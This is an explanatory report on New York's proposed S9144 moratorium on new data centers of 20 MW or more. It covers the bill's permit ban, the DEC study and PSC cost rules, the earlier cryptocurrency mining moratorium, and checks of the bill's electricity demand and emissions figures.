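# New York's Proposed Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers

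## Data centers, New York's grid and the regulators before 2026

On February 6, 2026, New York State Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9144, a bill to stop new state and local permits for data centers able to draw 20 megawatts (MW) or more, for at least three years and ninety days. Assembly member Anna Kelles sponsored the Assembly version. In June the legislature instead passed a separate act with a one-year moratorium, and in July Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower order of her own. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that the act had not yet reached her desk.

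### What a data center does and how much power it draws

A data center is a building or site full of computer servers that store and process data for people elsewhere, such as bank records, streamed films and AI chatbot answers. The servers run day and night, and most sites keep diesel generators for power cuts. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat, so every site also needs cooling, often with water.

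Very large data centers, usually meant for cloud computing or AI, are called "hyperscale", but no single legal threshold defines them. An amended version of the New York State Senate's *New York state sustainable data centers act* (2025) set the threshold at 10,000 square feet and 5,000 servers. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in Albany, uses the same server count and notes that developers propose hyperscale centers more often as demand for AI grows. The bill's floor area threshold is small by current standards, since the smallest of three buildings that a developer has proposed near Massena, in the far north of the state, would cover about 400,000 square feet.

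AI increases the size of data centers. The chips that train and run AI models draw several times as much power as an ordinary server processor. Training a large model also requires thousands of these chips to exchange results constantly, which works best when they are close together, so operators have a reason to build one huge site where they might once have built several smaller ones.

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount the site uses over time. A data center that drew 20 MW continuously for a year would use 20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 MWh. Real sites use less because they rarely run at their maximum. A site's load factor is its average draw divided by its maximum draw, and at a load factor of 0.8 the same data center would use about 140,000 MWh. The 20 MW threshold in S9144 refers to the amount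 a site is capable of drawing, regardless of its usual draw.

*Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) equated 200 MW with roughly 150,000 homes, which makes 20 MW about 15,000 homes, or a small city. This rough ratio implies that each home uses about 11.7 MWh a year, more than the average New York home, so 15,000 is probably too low for a site that always runs at full power. The count is lower for a site that averages less than full power.

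### Who decides what

No single agency in New York approves a data center. Cities, towns and villages control zoning. A town board writes the zoning law and can temporarily suspend approvals by passing a local moratorium. A planning board usually reviews each site plan, as Massena's is doing for the project mentioned above.

The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) issues the state's air, water and wetland permits. A data center may need an air permit for its generators or its own power plant, and water permits if it takes large amounts from a river or aquifer or discharges into one. A site that buys its electricity from the grid and its water from a town system may need few of these permits, so Hochul's July order, which pauses only state environmental permits, may affect it less.

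The Public Service Commission (PSC) sets the rates that utilities charge, and the Department of Public Service (DPS) is its staff agency. The PSC sorts customers into rate classes, which are groups that pay under the same price schedule, and decides which customers pay for new lines, substations and generation (cost allocation). If a utility builds a substation for one data center and the PSC assigns the cost to that customer, nobody else's bill changes. If the PSC spreads the cost across a class or across all customers, households help pay. The PSC has less control over the price of the power itself, which comes largely from wholesale markets.

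The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), a not-for-profit corporation that answers mainly to federal regulators, runs New York's wholesale electricity markets and operates its high-voltage grid. The state can require its own agencies to consult NYISO, as S9144 would have done, but it does not write NYISO's rules for connecting to the grid.

All these state and local decisions are subject to the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires public bodies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. The applicant describes the project on a standard form. The bodies whose approval is needed then choose a lead agency from among themselves, often the planning board, and it decides whether the project could do significant harm. If it finds no such risk, the review ends. Otherwise the project needs an environmental impact statement, which goes through a draft,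 a public comment period and a final version. Each body must then issue written findings before it may approve the project.

That procedure takes projects one at a time, so a town can examine one data center carefully and learn little about how ten of them would affect the state's power supply. The law also provides for a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), which puts a whole class of projects through the same steps, usually after an agency has set the questions in a document called the scope. A GEIS does not replace the review of each site. *Cryptic No More* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, records that DEC made this point about its GEIS on cryptocurrency mining and added that the general study can inform the individual reviews. A GEIS restricts projects only if someone turns its findings into rules.

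### How a large load joins the grid

A utility can connect a house with little thought for the rest of the system, but a customer that wants 200 MW could overload lines or leave a region short of power on a hot afternoon. Grid operators call such a customer a large load and study it separately.

The developer files a request that gives the location, the maximum draw and the date when it wants power. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and test it under strain, for instance at peak demand with a major line out of service. If the model shows overloads or low voltages, they work out which new lines, transformers or substations would fix them and how much those would cost. The developer then decides whether to sign an agreement or drop the plan. Projects at any stage of this process make up the interconnection queue, which can move slowly. The Rockefeller Institute found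 that a 300 MW proposal in the Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was "on hold" in June 2026 because of a backlog at NYISO.

Developers will build less than the queue lists. They often file requests before they have permits, financing or a tenant, and filing costs little compared with the building. A company looking for the quickest connection may file in several places, and in several states, for a single data center. Developers also tend to request the full size they hope to reach, though the servers may arrive over many years. Some withdraw once they see the bill for upgrades.

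The queue can include projects at an early stage. The Greenidge power plant on Seneca Lake, in the Finger Lakes, houses a bitcoin mine with more than 20,000 computers. Its owner, now called Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants to run a data center there, and Misdary found the company's request for 200 MW from the grid in NYISO's records. DEC told her in July 2026 that it had received no new application for the change of use, but a tally of the queue would still count all 200 MW.

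It is harder to say how much to discount the requests, since nobody knows in advance which will go ahead. This matters for S9144 because the bill's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), cites projected growth of more than 9,000 MW in the state's data center demand.

### The cryptocurrency moratorium of 2022

Greenidge was also where New York's earlier moratorium began. A Connecticut private equity firm restarted the mothballed gas-fired plant in 2017, and its use for bitcoin mining later drew wide press coverage. In *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*, Mantius (2021) described Kelles, then in her first Assembly term, as leading the push for a three-year statewide halt to energy-intensive mining.

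Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and the winner earns new coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so electricity use rises too. A Bitcoin mine looks much like a data center, a large building full of computers that run constantly.

The law Kelles got passed was narrower than her first proposal. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021), bound only DEC. For two years, DEC could not issue new air permits to power plants that burn carbon-based fuel and supply a proof-of-work mine directly, "behind the meter", rather than through the grid. It could still renew an existing permit if the renewal would not let the mine use more electricity. Mines that bought their power from the grid could keep operating and expand, and the law did not affect applications filed before it took effect.

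The same law ordered DEC, in consultation with DPS, to prepare a GEIS on proof-of-work mining within a year. Hochul signed the bill in November 2022, and DeWitt (2022) reported at the end of that month that the two agencies were beginning work. The final study was due on November 22, 2023, but DEC was still deciding what to study when that date passed. A notice from NYS DEC invited comments on a draft scope until February 9, 2024, and NYS DEC (2024) announced the final scope in April. In *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), published that October, the environmental law group Earthjustice complained that there was still no study and urged Hochul to give DEC the resources to finish it. The moratorium expired on November 22, 2024.

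DEC published its draft in May 2025, six months after the pause ended and eighteen months after the final version was due. The comment period closed that September. Earthjustice and 27 environmental organizations used their comments to press for a final version, according to a release that the watchdog group Reinvent Albany (2025) republished.

The draft relied on limited data. According to Arnold & Porter, New York does not require miners to report their electrical demand, so DEC used public information on 11 operations. Assuming that all of them used proof of work and ran at full capacity, it estimated their emissions at three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That figure is closer to an upper bound for those sites than to a measurement. DEC also listed policies the state might consider, from compulsory disclosure of energy sources to an outright ban, but by then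 the law no longer blocked any projects while officials decided.

The precedent is mixed for supporters of S9144. New York passed a moratorium on one energy-intensive industry and Hochul signed it, but DEC missed the one-year deadline for a study of a much smaller subject by a wide margin. Whether or not its sponsors had the earlier law in mind, S9144 addresses this problem. Its ban on permits would have ended only after DEC and the PSC had issued their rules, so a late study would have extended the moratorium.

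### Gonzalez's disclosure bill

Before she joined Krueger in proposing a moratorium, Gonzalez tried to regulate data centers while letting construction continue. She introduced S6394 on March 13, 2025, following an earlier version, S9960, from the previous legislative session. Much of the bill addressed the kind of lack of information that had hampered DEC's work on mining.

Under the original text of the *New York state sustainable data centers act* (2025), anyone planning a data center of 5 MW or more would have had to send the PSC a public report before starting construction. The report would cover expected electricity use and its sources, carbon emissions, waste heat, jobs and, for sites that needed a state withdrawal permit, water use. The operator would then have to hold at least two public hearings, one of them in the host community, and report again every year. An operator who failed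 to comply would have sixty days to do so, then face a fine of up to $10,000 and another $10,000 for each further day. A full year of daily fines would total $3.65 million, less than 0.2 percent of the $2 billion that the Tonawanda developer expects to spend.

The bill required more than disclosure. Data centers would have had to get a third of their energy through contracts for renewable power by 2030, two-thirds by 2035 and all of it by 2040. They could not have received discounts in contracts for fossil-fuel power. Low- and moderate-income households near a new data center would have received credits on their electricity bills for five years. But a developer who filed the report and held the hearings could still have built, because the bill gave the PSC no power to reject a project based on the report's contents.

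The Senate's energy committee approved the bill in May 2025 and sent it to the environmental committee, where Gonzalez amended it on June 9, according to Open States' *Relates to the regulation of energy consumption by data centers* (2025). The amended version, according to the New York State Senate text, moved the report to at least 180 days before construction and replaced the local credits with a surcharge on every data center of 5 MW or more. The PSC was to set the surcharge high enough to cover any rate increases caused by grid upgrades for data centers and any increase in energy supply costs that resulted directly from their operation. The money would have gone to the state's discount program for low-income customers, so households outside that program would still have paid the higher rates.

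S6394 did not advance further in 2025. By that December, more than 50 groups were calling for a full moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). Gonzalez carried her bill into the 2026 session in a reduced form. The later New York State Senate text drops the renewable quotas and the surcharge, and raises the threshold from 5 MW to 20 MW. Its definition of "data center" matches the one in S9144 almost word for word.

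## What the February 2026 bill would have done

S9144 would have banned permits for data centers, which it defined the same way as Gonzalez's disclosure bill. During the ban, DEC would have studied the industry and written environmental rules for it, and the PSC would have worked out how to make data centers pay the full cost of their power. Permits would have resumed only after both agencies had finished. The bill opens with ten legislative findings, on matters such as electricity demand and water use, that give the sponsors' reasons but would not be legally binding.

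### Which sites the bill covers

The original text, as the New York State Senate printed it, counts everything fixed in place on a site, including the server racks, as part of the data center. The site must be "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more". Its main purpose must be to process, store or move data, host websites, support streaming or provide similar services. For these similar services, the bill refers to code 518210 of the North American Industry Classification System, which sorts businesses by what they do. HigherGov's online directory entry *518210* lists cloud computing, application hosting and automated data processing among its examples.

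The bill's definition of a data center mentions neither AI nor cryptocurrency. The moratorium would have applied equally to a 20 MW site that stored bank records and one that trained chatbots, but not to a factory that drew ten times as much power. It would have covered a bitcoin mine only if agencies or courts treated mining as data processing or a similar service. The definition includes equipment installed in an existing building, so the ban would have applied to the conversion of Greenidge's mine into a 200 MW data center if the owner needed any new permit for it.

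The threshold depends on how much power a site is capable of using, so a building wired for 40 MW would count even if it opened with 10 MW of servers. A developer could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting up a project, because the bill adds together everything on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" that one company, or several companies under common control, owns or operates. Control means the power to direct a company's management through shares, a contract or some other means.

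If two subsidiaries of the same parent company each built a 12 MW hall on neighboring lots, the bill would treat the halls as a single 24 MW data center. If two unrelated companies built and ran the same halls, neither would count. One company could also build a 19 MW data center in each of three towns without reaching the threshold, unless the sites were "otherwise connected", which the bill does not define.

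### The ban on permits

The bill prohibits state agencies, local governments and public benefit corporations from issuing "new permits of any kind" for siting, building or starting to operate a data center. Public benefit corporations are bodies that the state creates to run services such as power and water supply.

This is much broader than the cryptocurrency law of 2022, which bound only DEC. A data center may need little from DEC, but it almost always needs a building permit. S9144 would have required the town to refuse that permit, even if the town board wanted the project. The original text contains no hardship waiver and no exemption for publicly owned data centers.

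The ban would not have covered federal permits, or NYISO's interconnection studies, because NYISO is not a state body. A developer could have kept its place in the interconnection queue during the moratorium and had its grid studies ready when permitting resumed.

The ban would have taken effect thirty days after the bill became law and applied to all permits "pending or filed after" that date. It would have stopped applications already under review, however long ago they were filed, whereas the 2022 law spared applications filed before it took effect. Agencies could still have granted permits during those thirty days, which would have given developers a reason to press for quick decisions.

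S9144 would not have revoked any existing permit. But according to the law firm DLA Piper's client alert *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026), it would have applied to any further permits that an unfinished data center needed. For example, a developer with site plan approval, a building permit and a half-built hall might still have lacked an air permit for the backup generators. The developer could have finished the work already permitted, but might then have had to leave the hall idle until the moratorium ended.

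Sites under 20 MW could have gone ahead under the bill, and so could larger ones whose developers already held every permit they needed. Nixon Peabody, another law firm, therefore overstated the bill's effect when it warned its clients that the bill "would immediately halt all new data center development in New York".

### The environmental study and DEC's rules

During the moratorium DEC would have prepared a GEIS on data centers, in consultation with DPS and NYISO. The study would start with an inventory of the state's existing data centers (their number, location, acreage and power capacity), a list of active proposals and a projection of future growth. It would then cover:

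- **Electricity:** how much data centers use and where it comes from, and how they affect each rate class, the interconnection queue, the transmission system and utilities' spending plans.
- **Water:** how much they take and from which sources, how much they return and how much evaporates, and the effect on water rates.
- **Land:** acreage, rezoning, the loss of prime farmland, and changes in land values and property taxes within ten miles.
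- **Pollution:** greenhouse gases, other air pollutants, water pollution (including heat) and noise, at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile.
- **Electronic waste:** how much of each type data centers produce, and how operators dispose of it or recycle it.

DEC would also review existing laws and recommend new regulations or legislation. The public would have at least 120 days to comment on a draft. DEC would have to hold an in-person hearing in each of nine regions, from western New York to Long Island.

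Some of these questions need figures for individual sites, such as the greenhouse gases that each existing data center emits, but the bill did not require operators to supply them. DEC had run into this problem with cryptocurrency mining. For data centers, it would have had to rely on its existing powers, other agencies' records and the operators' cooperation. Gonzalez's disclosure bill would have made some of the missing figures available if the legislature had passed both bills.

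Forecasting was also difficult because developers keep adding projects to the queue and withdrawing them. S9144 would have allowed DEC to base its projections solely on the data available when the law took effect, so the agency would not have had to redo them every time the queue changed. But the forecast could have been three years old by the time rules were issued.

The bill would have required DEC to draw on the study when writing the regulations and to design them, "to the greatest possible extent", to minimize energy use, water use, noise, greenhouse gas emissions and other pollution. The regulations would also have had to require a minimum amount of renewable electricity, generated on or off the site, and energy storage. The bill set no numerical standards for these requirements, whereas the first version of Gonzalez's disclosure bill specified its renewable quotas in the text.

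The phrase "greatest possible extent" favors strict rules, and the clause does not mention cost. But every large data center uses a great deal of electricity, so DEC would have had to decide what counted as minimizing that use. It might have set an efficiency standard for cooling systems, or even limited the size of data centers. A company deciding whether to wait out the moratorium could not have known which rules DEC would choose.

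### Making data centers pay their costs

The PSC would first have reported on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates for homes, businesses and industry, and how operators could reduce those effects without more government spending. It would also have had to consider its own options, including a separate rate class for data centers. As with the GEIS, the public would have had at least 120 days to comment on a draft.

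The PSC would then have issued orders to ensure that data centers paid "all costs" of supplying them with electricity and gas. The bill's list of costs includes new power plants, transmission lines and distribution equipment. It also includes increases in wholesale electricity prices, capacity prices (payments to power plants for being available when needed) and the market prices of natural gas and oil.

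It is fairly simple to charge a data center for a substation that serves nobody else, but much harder to charge it for a change in market prices. Suppose new data centers push up the wholesale price by $2 per MWh, and a utility's other customers use 10 million MWh a year. Those customers would pay $20 million more, but no bill would show data centers as the cause. The PSC would have to estimate what the price would have been without them and divide the difference among the data centers responsible. It would then need a way to return the money, perhaps through an extra charge on data centers and a credit for everyone else.

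Data centers' effect on fuel prices would be even harder to isolate, since those prices also depend on weather, exports and demand far beyond New York. The bill left the PSC to find a method. If the PSC could produce only a rough estimate, households might still have paid some of the cost, or data centers might have paid for price increases they did not cause.

The moratorium would not have applied to data centers already in operation, but the PSC's orders and DEC's regulations would have covered those able to draw 20 MW or more. Their owners could later have faced both higher charges and new environmental rules.

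### Why three years was a minimum

The bill's text set a minimum of three years for the moratorium. The sponsors' memo, reproduced in w.media's *New York lawmakers propose temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026), gives the length as "a minimum of three years and ninety days". In February Food & Water Watch described the bill as "a temporary, three-year pause", and MultiState, a government relations firm, wrote that it would halt construction "for up to three years", which treats the minimum as a maximum.

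DEC could not issue its final regulations until three years after the law took effect. The PSC could not issue its cost orders until three years after enactment. Permits would resume ninety days after both agencies had acted, so the slower agency would set the date. If Hochul had signed the bill on June 30, 2026, the timetable would have been as follows:

| Step | Timing in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
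| Ban takes effect | Thirtieth day after the bill becomes law | July 30, 2026 |
| PSC finishes its report | Within 18 months of the bill becoming law | December 30, 2027, at the latest |
| DEC finishes the GEIS | At least 18 months after the bill becomes law | December 30, 2027, at the earliest |
| PSC issues its cost orders | At least three years after enactment | June 30, 2029, at the earliest |
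| DEC issues its regulations | At least three years after the law takes effect | July 30, 2029, at the earliest |
| Agencies can grant permits again | Ninety days after both DEC and the PSC have acted | October 28, 2029, at the earliest |

The bill would have set a deadline for the PSC's report but not for DEC's environmental study. To meet that deadline, the PSC would have had to publish its draft by about September 1, 2027, or earlier to leave time to consider comments. DEC could not have completed its study before the PSC's deadline, so the PSC would almost certainly have written its report without DEC's final findings. The PSC would have had those findings in time for the cost orders.

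DEC's study of cryptocurrency mining gives some idea of how long the data center study might have taken. DEC published the mining draft about thirty months after Hochul signed the law requiring it. At the same pace, the data center draft would have come out at the end of December 2028, with comments open until late April 2029. DEC would then have had three months to finish the study and adopt regulations by the earliest permitted date. That schedule would have been very tight, because new state regulations normally need their own public comment period. If DEC had adopted the regulations two years after the earliest permitted date, agencies could not have granted a permit until late October 2031.

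The bill has no fallback date for permits to resume if an agency was late. A developer who sued DEC over the delay would have had no missed deadline to cite, although the legislature could still have changed the law. A governor who opposed data centers could have prolonged the moratorium by giving DEC too few staff to finish its work, but no governor could have shortened the three years without new legislation.

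The bill also doesn't make clear when the PSC would have finished. No permits could be issued until it had taken "all actions required", including any orders "necessary" to make data centers bear all their costs. The sponsors' memo refers to orders that the PSC "deems necessary", which would leave the decision to the commission, but the bill lacks that phrase and doesn't assign anyone to certify that the PSC is done. Opponents of a project could have argued in court that households were still bearing some of the costs, and that the first permits had therefore been issued too soon.

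### What the amended version changed

The sponsors had amended the bill by May 27, 2026, when the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposed it, cited the new version, S9144-A, in its post *State Bill of Shame* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A10141 Summary* lists the amended Assembly bill as identical to S9144-A. The amendment kept the 20 MW threshold, the findings and the three-year minimum.

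The amended New York State Senate text widens the ban in one way and narrows it in another. It widens the ban by replacing "new permits of any kind" with any "permit, certificate, license, or other form of approval". Under the old wording, a developer might have argued that a planning board's site plan approval was not a permit. The new wording makes that argument much harder.

S9144-A exempts the renewal, modification, reissuance or recertification of an existing permit or other approval. Renewals matter to data centers that are already running, such as one whose air permit expires in 2028. Modifications are a bigger concession. Unlike the renewal exemption in the 2022 cryptocurrency law, this exemption doesn't limit extra electricity use, so an operator that could expand by modifying existing approvals, without new ones, might have added a good deal of capacity during the moratorium.

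S9144-A also replaces the GEIS with an "environmental impact report". The subjects, comment period and hearings remain, but the amended bill no longer requires DEC to prepare the study under the State Environmental Quality Review Act. This would have freed the agency from that law's formal steps, such as written findings, and perhaps from some lawsuits over whether it had followed them. But a town board reviewing a single data center could not have relied on the report as it can on a GEIS.

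Under a new requirement, the report had to cover the effects of data centers, including health effects, on disadvantaged communities and recognized Indigenous nations within ten miles. New York's climate law uses the term "disadvantaged communities" for places that the state identifies as carrying a heavy share of pollution and other burdens. The requirement was immediately relevant to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, which was fighting a proposed data center on the border of its territory, according to a campaigner quoted in Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

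The amendment would also have required DEC to consult the Department of Health on both the report and the regulations. It made avoiding burdens on disadvantaged communities one of the aims of those regulations. S9144-A also specifies that the new rules would add to existing air and water requirements, so a data center could not have claimed that they replaced its ordinary permits.

S9144-A also extends the PSC's report and cost orders to the New York Power Authority, which sells low-cost hydropower to some businesses, and the Long Island Power Authority. State law largely exempts New York's public power authorities from the PSC's control, so without this change, a data center that bought its power from either authority might have avoided charges that others had to pay. The environmental report would have examined the spending plans of these authorities, municipal electric utilities, and public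 water and sewer bodies, while the original study covered only utility corporations.

### Sponsors and progress

Krueger and Gonzalez were the only senators named on the bill when it went to the Senate's Environmental Conservation Committee on February 6. A later record from the legislation tracker BillTrack50, *NY S09144* (2026), lists 13 sponsors, all Democrats. The amended version has 17 sponsors in the 63-member Senate.

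Kelles introduced A10141 on February 9, and it went to the Assembly's Environmental Conservation Committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *NY A10141* (2026). That early record lists 12 sponsors. The amended text published by the New York State Senate names 30, and the Assembly's later summary lists Kelles and 54 cosponsors. Those 55 members are more than a third of the 150-member Assembly, but 21 short of a majority.

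Both bills stayed in committee. The words "committee discharged" in the printed text of S9144-A refer to a step in amending the bill, which went straight back to the same committee. Krueger's page on the New York State Senate website also lists it there. In June, the legislature instead passed an act that contains a one-year pause. Kelles told constituents in a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026) that the pause drew on her moratorium bill.

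## The bill's figures on electricity demand and emissions

Findings 2 to 6 of S9144 cover electricity demand and emissions. The sponsors gave no sources for them, but most of the numbers also appear in material from Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that campaigned for the bill, and the endnotes there cite earlier sources.

### Finding 2: more electricity than 28 million households

The sponsors wrote that US data centers were projected to triple in the next five years and would then use more electricity than 28 million households. The same household figure appears in Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published ten months before the bill. The group started from "one projection" that energy demand from AI servers and data centers might triple in five years, and calculated that AI in the United States could use 300 TWh a year by 2028, enough for more than 28 million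 households. That is 10.7 MWh per household, close to the national average.

The projection behind the electricity figure probably comes from a 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Food & Water Watch's *New York's Data Center Crisis* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, cites that report for a companion estimate of AI's water use.

The original estimate covered AI alone, but the bill applies it to all data centers and so understates how much electricity a tripling would take. A letter to Congress that Food & Water Watch circulated in December 2025 also applied it to all data centers, in nearly the same words as the bill, but gave the figure as "about 30 million households". Slocum (2025), in a written statement for a House hearing, put data centers' use at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity. Three times that is 528 TWh, enough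 for about 49 million households at 10.7 MWh each.

A tripling is near the top of the range of forecasts. WRI, an environmental research organization, cites the Berkeley laboratory's projection that data centers could use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. If total US consumption stayed at its 2023 level, that would be about 480 TWh, or 2.7 times what data centers used in 2023.

More recent data make the original AI estimate look high. According to a United Nations University study reported by Carrier Management (2026), the world's data centers used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025, a fifth of it for AI. That is about 90 TWh for AI worldwide, so AI in the United States alone would have to use more than three times as much by 2028 to reach 300 TWh. All US data centers together would need much less growth to reach that figure, since the International Energy Agency estimated that they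 already used about 200 TWh in 2024.

### Finding 3: 9,000 MW and New York's households

In finding 3, the sponsors wrote that data center electricity usage in New York "has been projected to increase by more than 9,000 MW". They described this as about double the electricity use of all the state's households.

The 9,000 MW figure comes from NYISO's interconnection queue. Krueger and Kelles made the same comparison in a newspaper commentary on March 5, using 9.5 GW. Amendola and Lombardi (2026) checked the comparison for the fact-checking service PolitiFact in *Proposed data centers in New York would use significant energy*. Krueger's office sent them to a NYISO spreadsheet of 35 proposed projects and explained how it had estimated household use. It divided an average of 576 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per household per month by the 744 hours in a 31-day month, rounded the result up to 0.8 kilowatts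 and multiplied by 7.8 million households to get 6.24 GW. Even on the office's own numbers, the data centers would draw about one and a half times as much as households, not twice as much.

That calculation also compares the most power that data centers might draw with the average that households draw. Comparing energy use over a full year is better. At 576 kWh a month, 7.8 million households use 53.9 TWh a year. New York used 151 TWh in 2025, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026), so the households' share is 36 percent. An economist told PolitiFact to expect a residential share of just over a third.

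If data centers drew 9,000 MW in every hour of the year, they would use 9,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 78.8 TWh. A load factor of 70 percent is more realistic, but it may still be too high. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici et al., 2026) uses 58 percent as its central estimate, because operators size a site's electrical equipment for the hottest days and for later expansion. It uses 70 percent as a high case for sites that do a lot of AI training.

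| New data center demand | Load factor | Electricity per year | Multiple of household use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 MW | 100% | 78.8 TWh | 1.5 |
| 9,000 MW | 70% | 55.2 TWh | 1.0 |
| 9,000 MW | 58% | 45.7 TWh | 0.8 |

To use twice as much electricity as households, data centers would have to draw about 12,300 MW all year. Food & Water Watch had dropped the doubling figure by April, when its fact sheet gave "about 1.5 times" household use, which is correct if the data centers always run at full power. The amended bill kept "approximately double".

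The risk of blackouts depends more on peak demand than on annual use. Kenneth Gillingham, the Yale economist whom Amendola and Lombardi consulted, applied the residential share to New York's summer peak of roughly 30 GW and got 10 or 11 GW for households. The data centers' 9.5 GW would nearly match that. PolitiFact rated the "double" claim Mostly False, but Gillingham called an addition of that size "enormous" and said the grid was unprepared for it.

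### How large the queue is and how much of it NYISO expects

The word "projected" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because NYISO's forecast of what developers will build is much lower than the queue.

Published counts of the queue also vary widely. When the bill came out, S&P Global (2026) reported 6,055 MW of large loads, a third less than the sponsors' figure, because it used NYISO's count from the previous July. NYISO's independent market monitor (NYISO MMU, 2026) found that most projects in the queue in March 2026 had joined during 2025.

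| Date | What the count covers | Projects | Requested power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | All large loads | 6 | 1,045 MW | NYISO |
| July 2025 | All large loads | 29 | 6,055 MW | NYISO |
| Early March 2026 | Data center list used by Krueger's office | 35 | About 9,500 MW | Amendola and Lombardi |
| March 2026 | All large loads | Not stated | Over 12,000 MW | NYISO MMU |
| Spring 2026 | Later version of the data center list | Not stated | About 11,000 MW | Amendola and Lombardi |
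| May 1, 2026 | All large loads | 51 | 12,670 MW | NYISO |

Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. The count had reached 48 projects by December 31, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. NYISO's total of 12,670 MW for large loads overstates data center demand because it also includes semiconductor plants, other factories and hydrogen production. These other loads probably account for most of the gap between that total and the 11,000 MW figure.

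Few of these projects are close to operating. Of the 51 in the queue on May 1, 33 had not completed the study that tests their effect on the grid, and only one was under construction. The market monitor found that only about 500 MW of large loads, mainly cryptocurrency mines, had entered service in New York in the past decade. The requests far exceed that amount, though the record predates the AI boom and is a weak guide to the next ten years.

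In 2025, NYISO expected roughly 2,500 to 4,000 MW of new large loads to be running by 2035. In its 2026 report, it expected up to about 2,880 MW by 2040. The queue of requests had doubled by then, but NYISO did not expect more to be built. The 2026 figure includes factories as well as data centers, and is less than a quarter of the queue. At a 70 percent load factor, 2,880 MW of load would use 17.7 TWh a year, about a third of what New York's households use.

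According to the analytics firm Modo Energy (2026), NYISO forecast that large loads' electricity use would rise from 3.7 TWh in 2025 to 15.1 TWh in 2030, then level off at 19.3 TWh by the mid-2030s. Most of the increase would come by 2030, and S9144 would have kept new sites from getting permits for part of that time.

NYISO's forecast could be too high or too low. NYISO warns in its 2026 report that many proposals outside the baseline forecast could advance quickly and start operating within ten years. But the sponsors presented the whole list of proposals as the projection, and their claim would have been stronger with the smaller figure of 2,880 MW. That increase equals about 9 percent of the state's 2025 summer peak of 31,405 MW, and the grid has little spare capacity.

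### NYISO's reliability warnings

Since 2019, owners have shut down 4.4 GW of generating capacity in New York and developers have added 2.9 GW. NYISO calculates that spare summer capacity in its baseline assessment fell from 2,227 MW in 2018 to 417 MW in 2026. One 500 MW data center, the size of the largest proposals Food & Water Watch lists, could use all 417 MW if it ran at full power during peak demand.

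The most urgent shortfalls are in and around New York City. NYISO found that from the summer of 2026, the city's grid might not be able to meet peak demand if it lost a major power line or plant. Long Island could face the same problem from the summer of 2027. NYISO attributed these problems to plant retirements, rising demand, limited transmission and the risk of delays to planned projects. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, a large power line from Canada to the city, began delivering electricity in May 2026, but NYISO concluded that it would not eliminate the shortfall in the long run.

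Data centers did not create the present shortage, and stopping new ones would not end it. New ones could make it worse, both because of their size and because many can't easily cut back when supplies are tight. They can also take less time to build than power plants or transmission lines, so demand may arrive before the supply meant to serve it. NYISO notes that some large customers can reduce their use in an emergency, and that even small reductions help.

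Supporters of S9144 cite these warnings, but NYISO wants more supply of every kind, including modernized gas plants, and doesn't call for a pause in new demand. It blames state climate and permitting policies for discouraging investment. Its engineering studies are better evidence on the size of the shortfall than on which policy should fix it.

### Finding 4: fossil fuels and carbon intensity

In finding 4, the sponsors wrote that 56 percent of data centers' electricity comes from fossil fuels and that the average carbon intensity of their electricity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit) is 48 percent above the national average. Both figures come from *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which Food & Water Watch's fact sheet also cites.

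The researchers gathered data on 2,132 data centers that operated between September 2023 and August 2024, excluding cryptocurrency mines. They knew the power capacity of 1,795 and used a statistical model to estimate the rest from features such as floor area and climate. They assumed each site ran at 75 percent of its capacity, which gave a total electricity use of 192.64 TWh.

No one can trace electricity from one power plant to one customer on a shared grid. The researchers therefore assigned each data center to its balancing authority, the body that matches supply and demand in a region, and assumed that every plant there served the data center in proportion to its output. If gas plants produced 40 percent of a region's electricity, the researchers counted 40 percent of a data center's power there as gas. By this method, fossil fuels supplied 56 percent of the data centers' electricity,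 nuclear plants 21 percent and renewables 22 percent. The carbon intensity of that electricity was 548 grams per kWh, against a national average of 369.

The 56 percent figure is a sound estimate of the average fossil fuel share of electricity in the regions where data centers are located, but it doesn't support the sponsors' claim that data centers "disproportionately use fossil fuels". Fossil fuels supplied about 60 percent of all US electricity in 2023. Heavier reliance on coal, the dirtiest fossil fuel, could still make data centers' electricity more carbon-intensive than average, but the researchers put coal's share at 16 percent, about the same as the national figure.

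This makes it hard to see how the 48 percent can be right. Guidi and colleagues' 2026 study of 403 hyperscale sites has the same problem. It covers May 2024 to April 2025 and puts the fossil share at 53.9 percent, but also finds a carbon intensity about 48 percent above average. Its figures for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, can be checked. Coal supplied 13.8 percent of the power there and gas 45.5 percent. A typical coal plant emits about 1,000 grams per kWh and a typical gas plant about 430, so the average should be near 335 grams, but the study reports 535.

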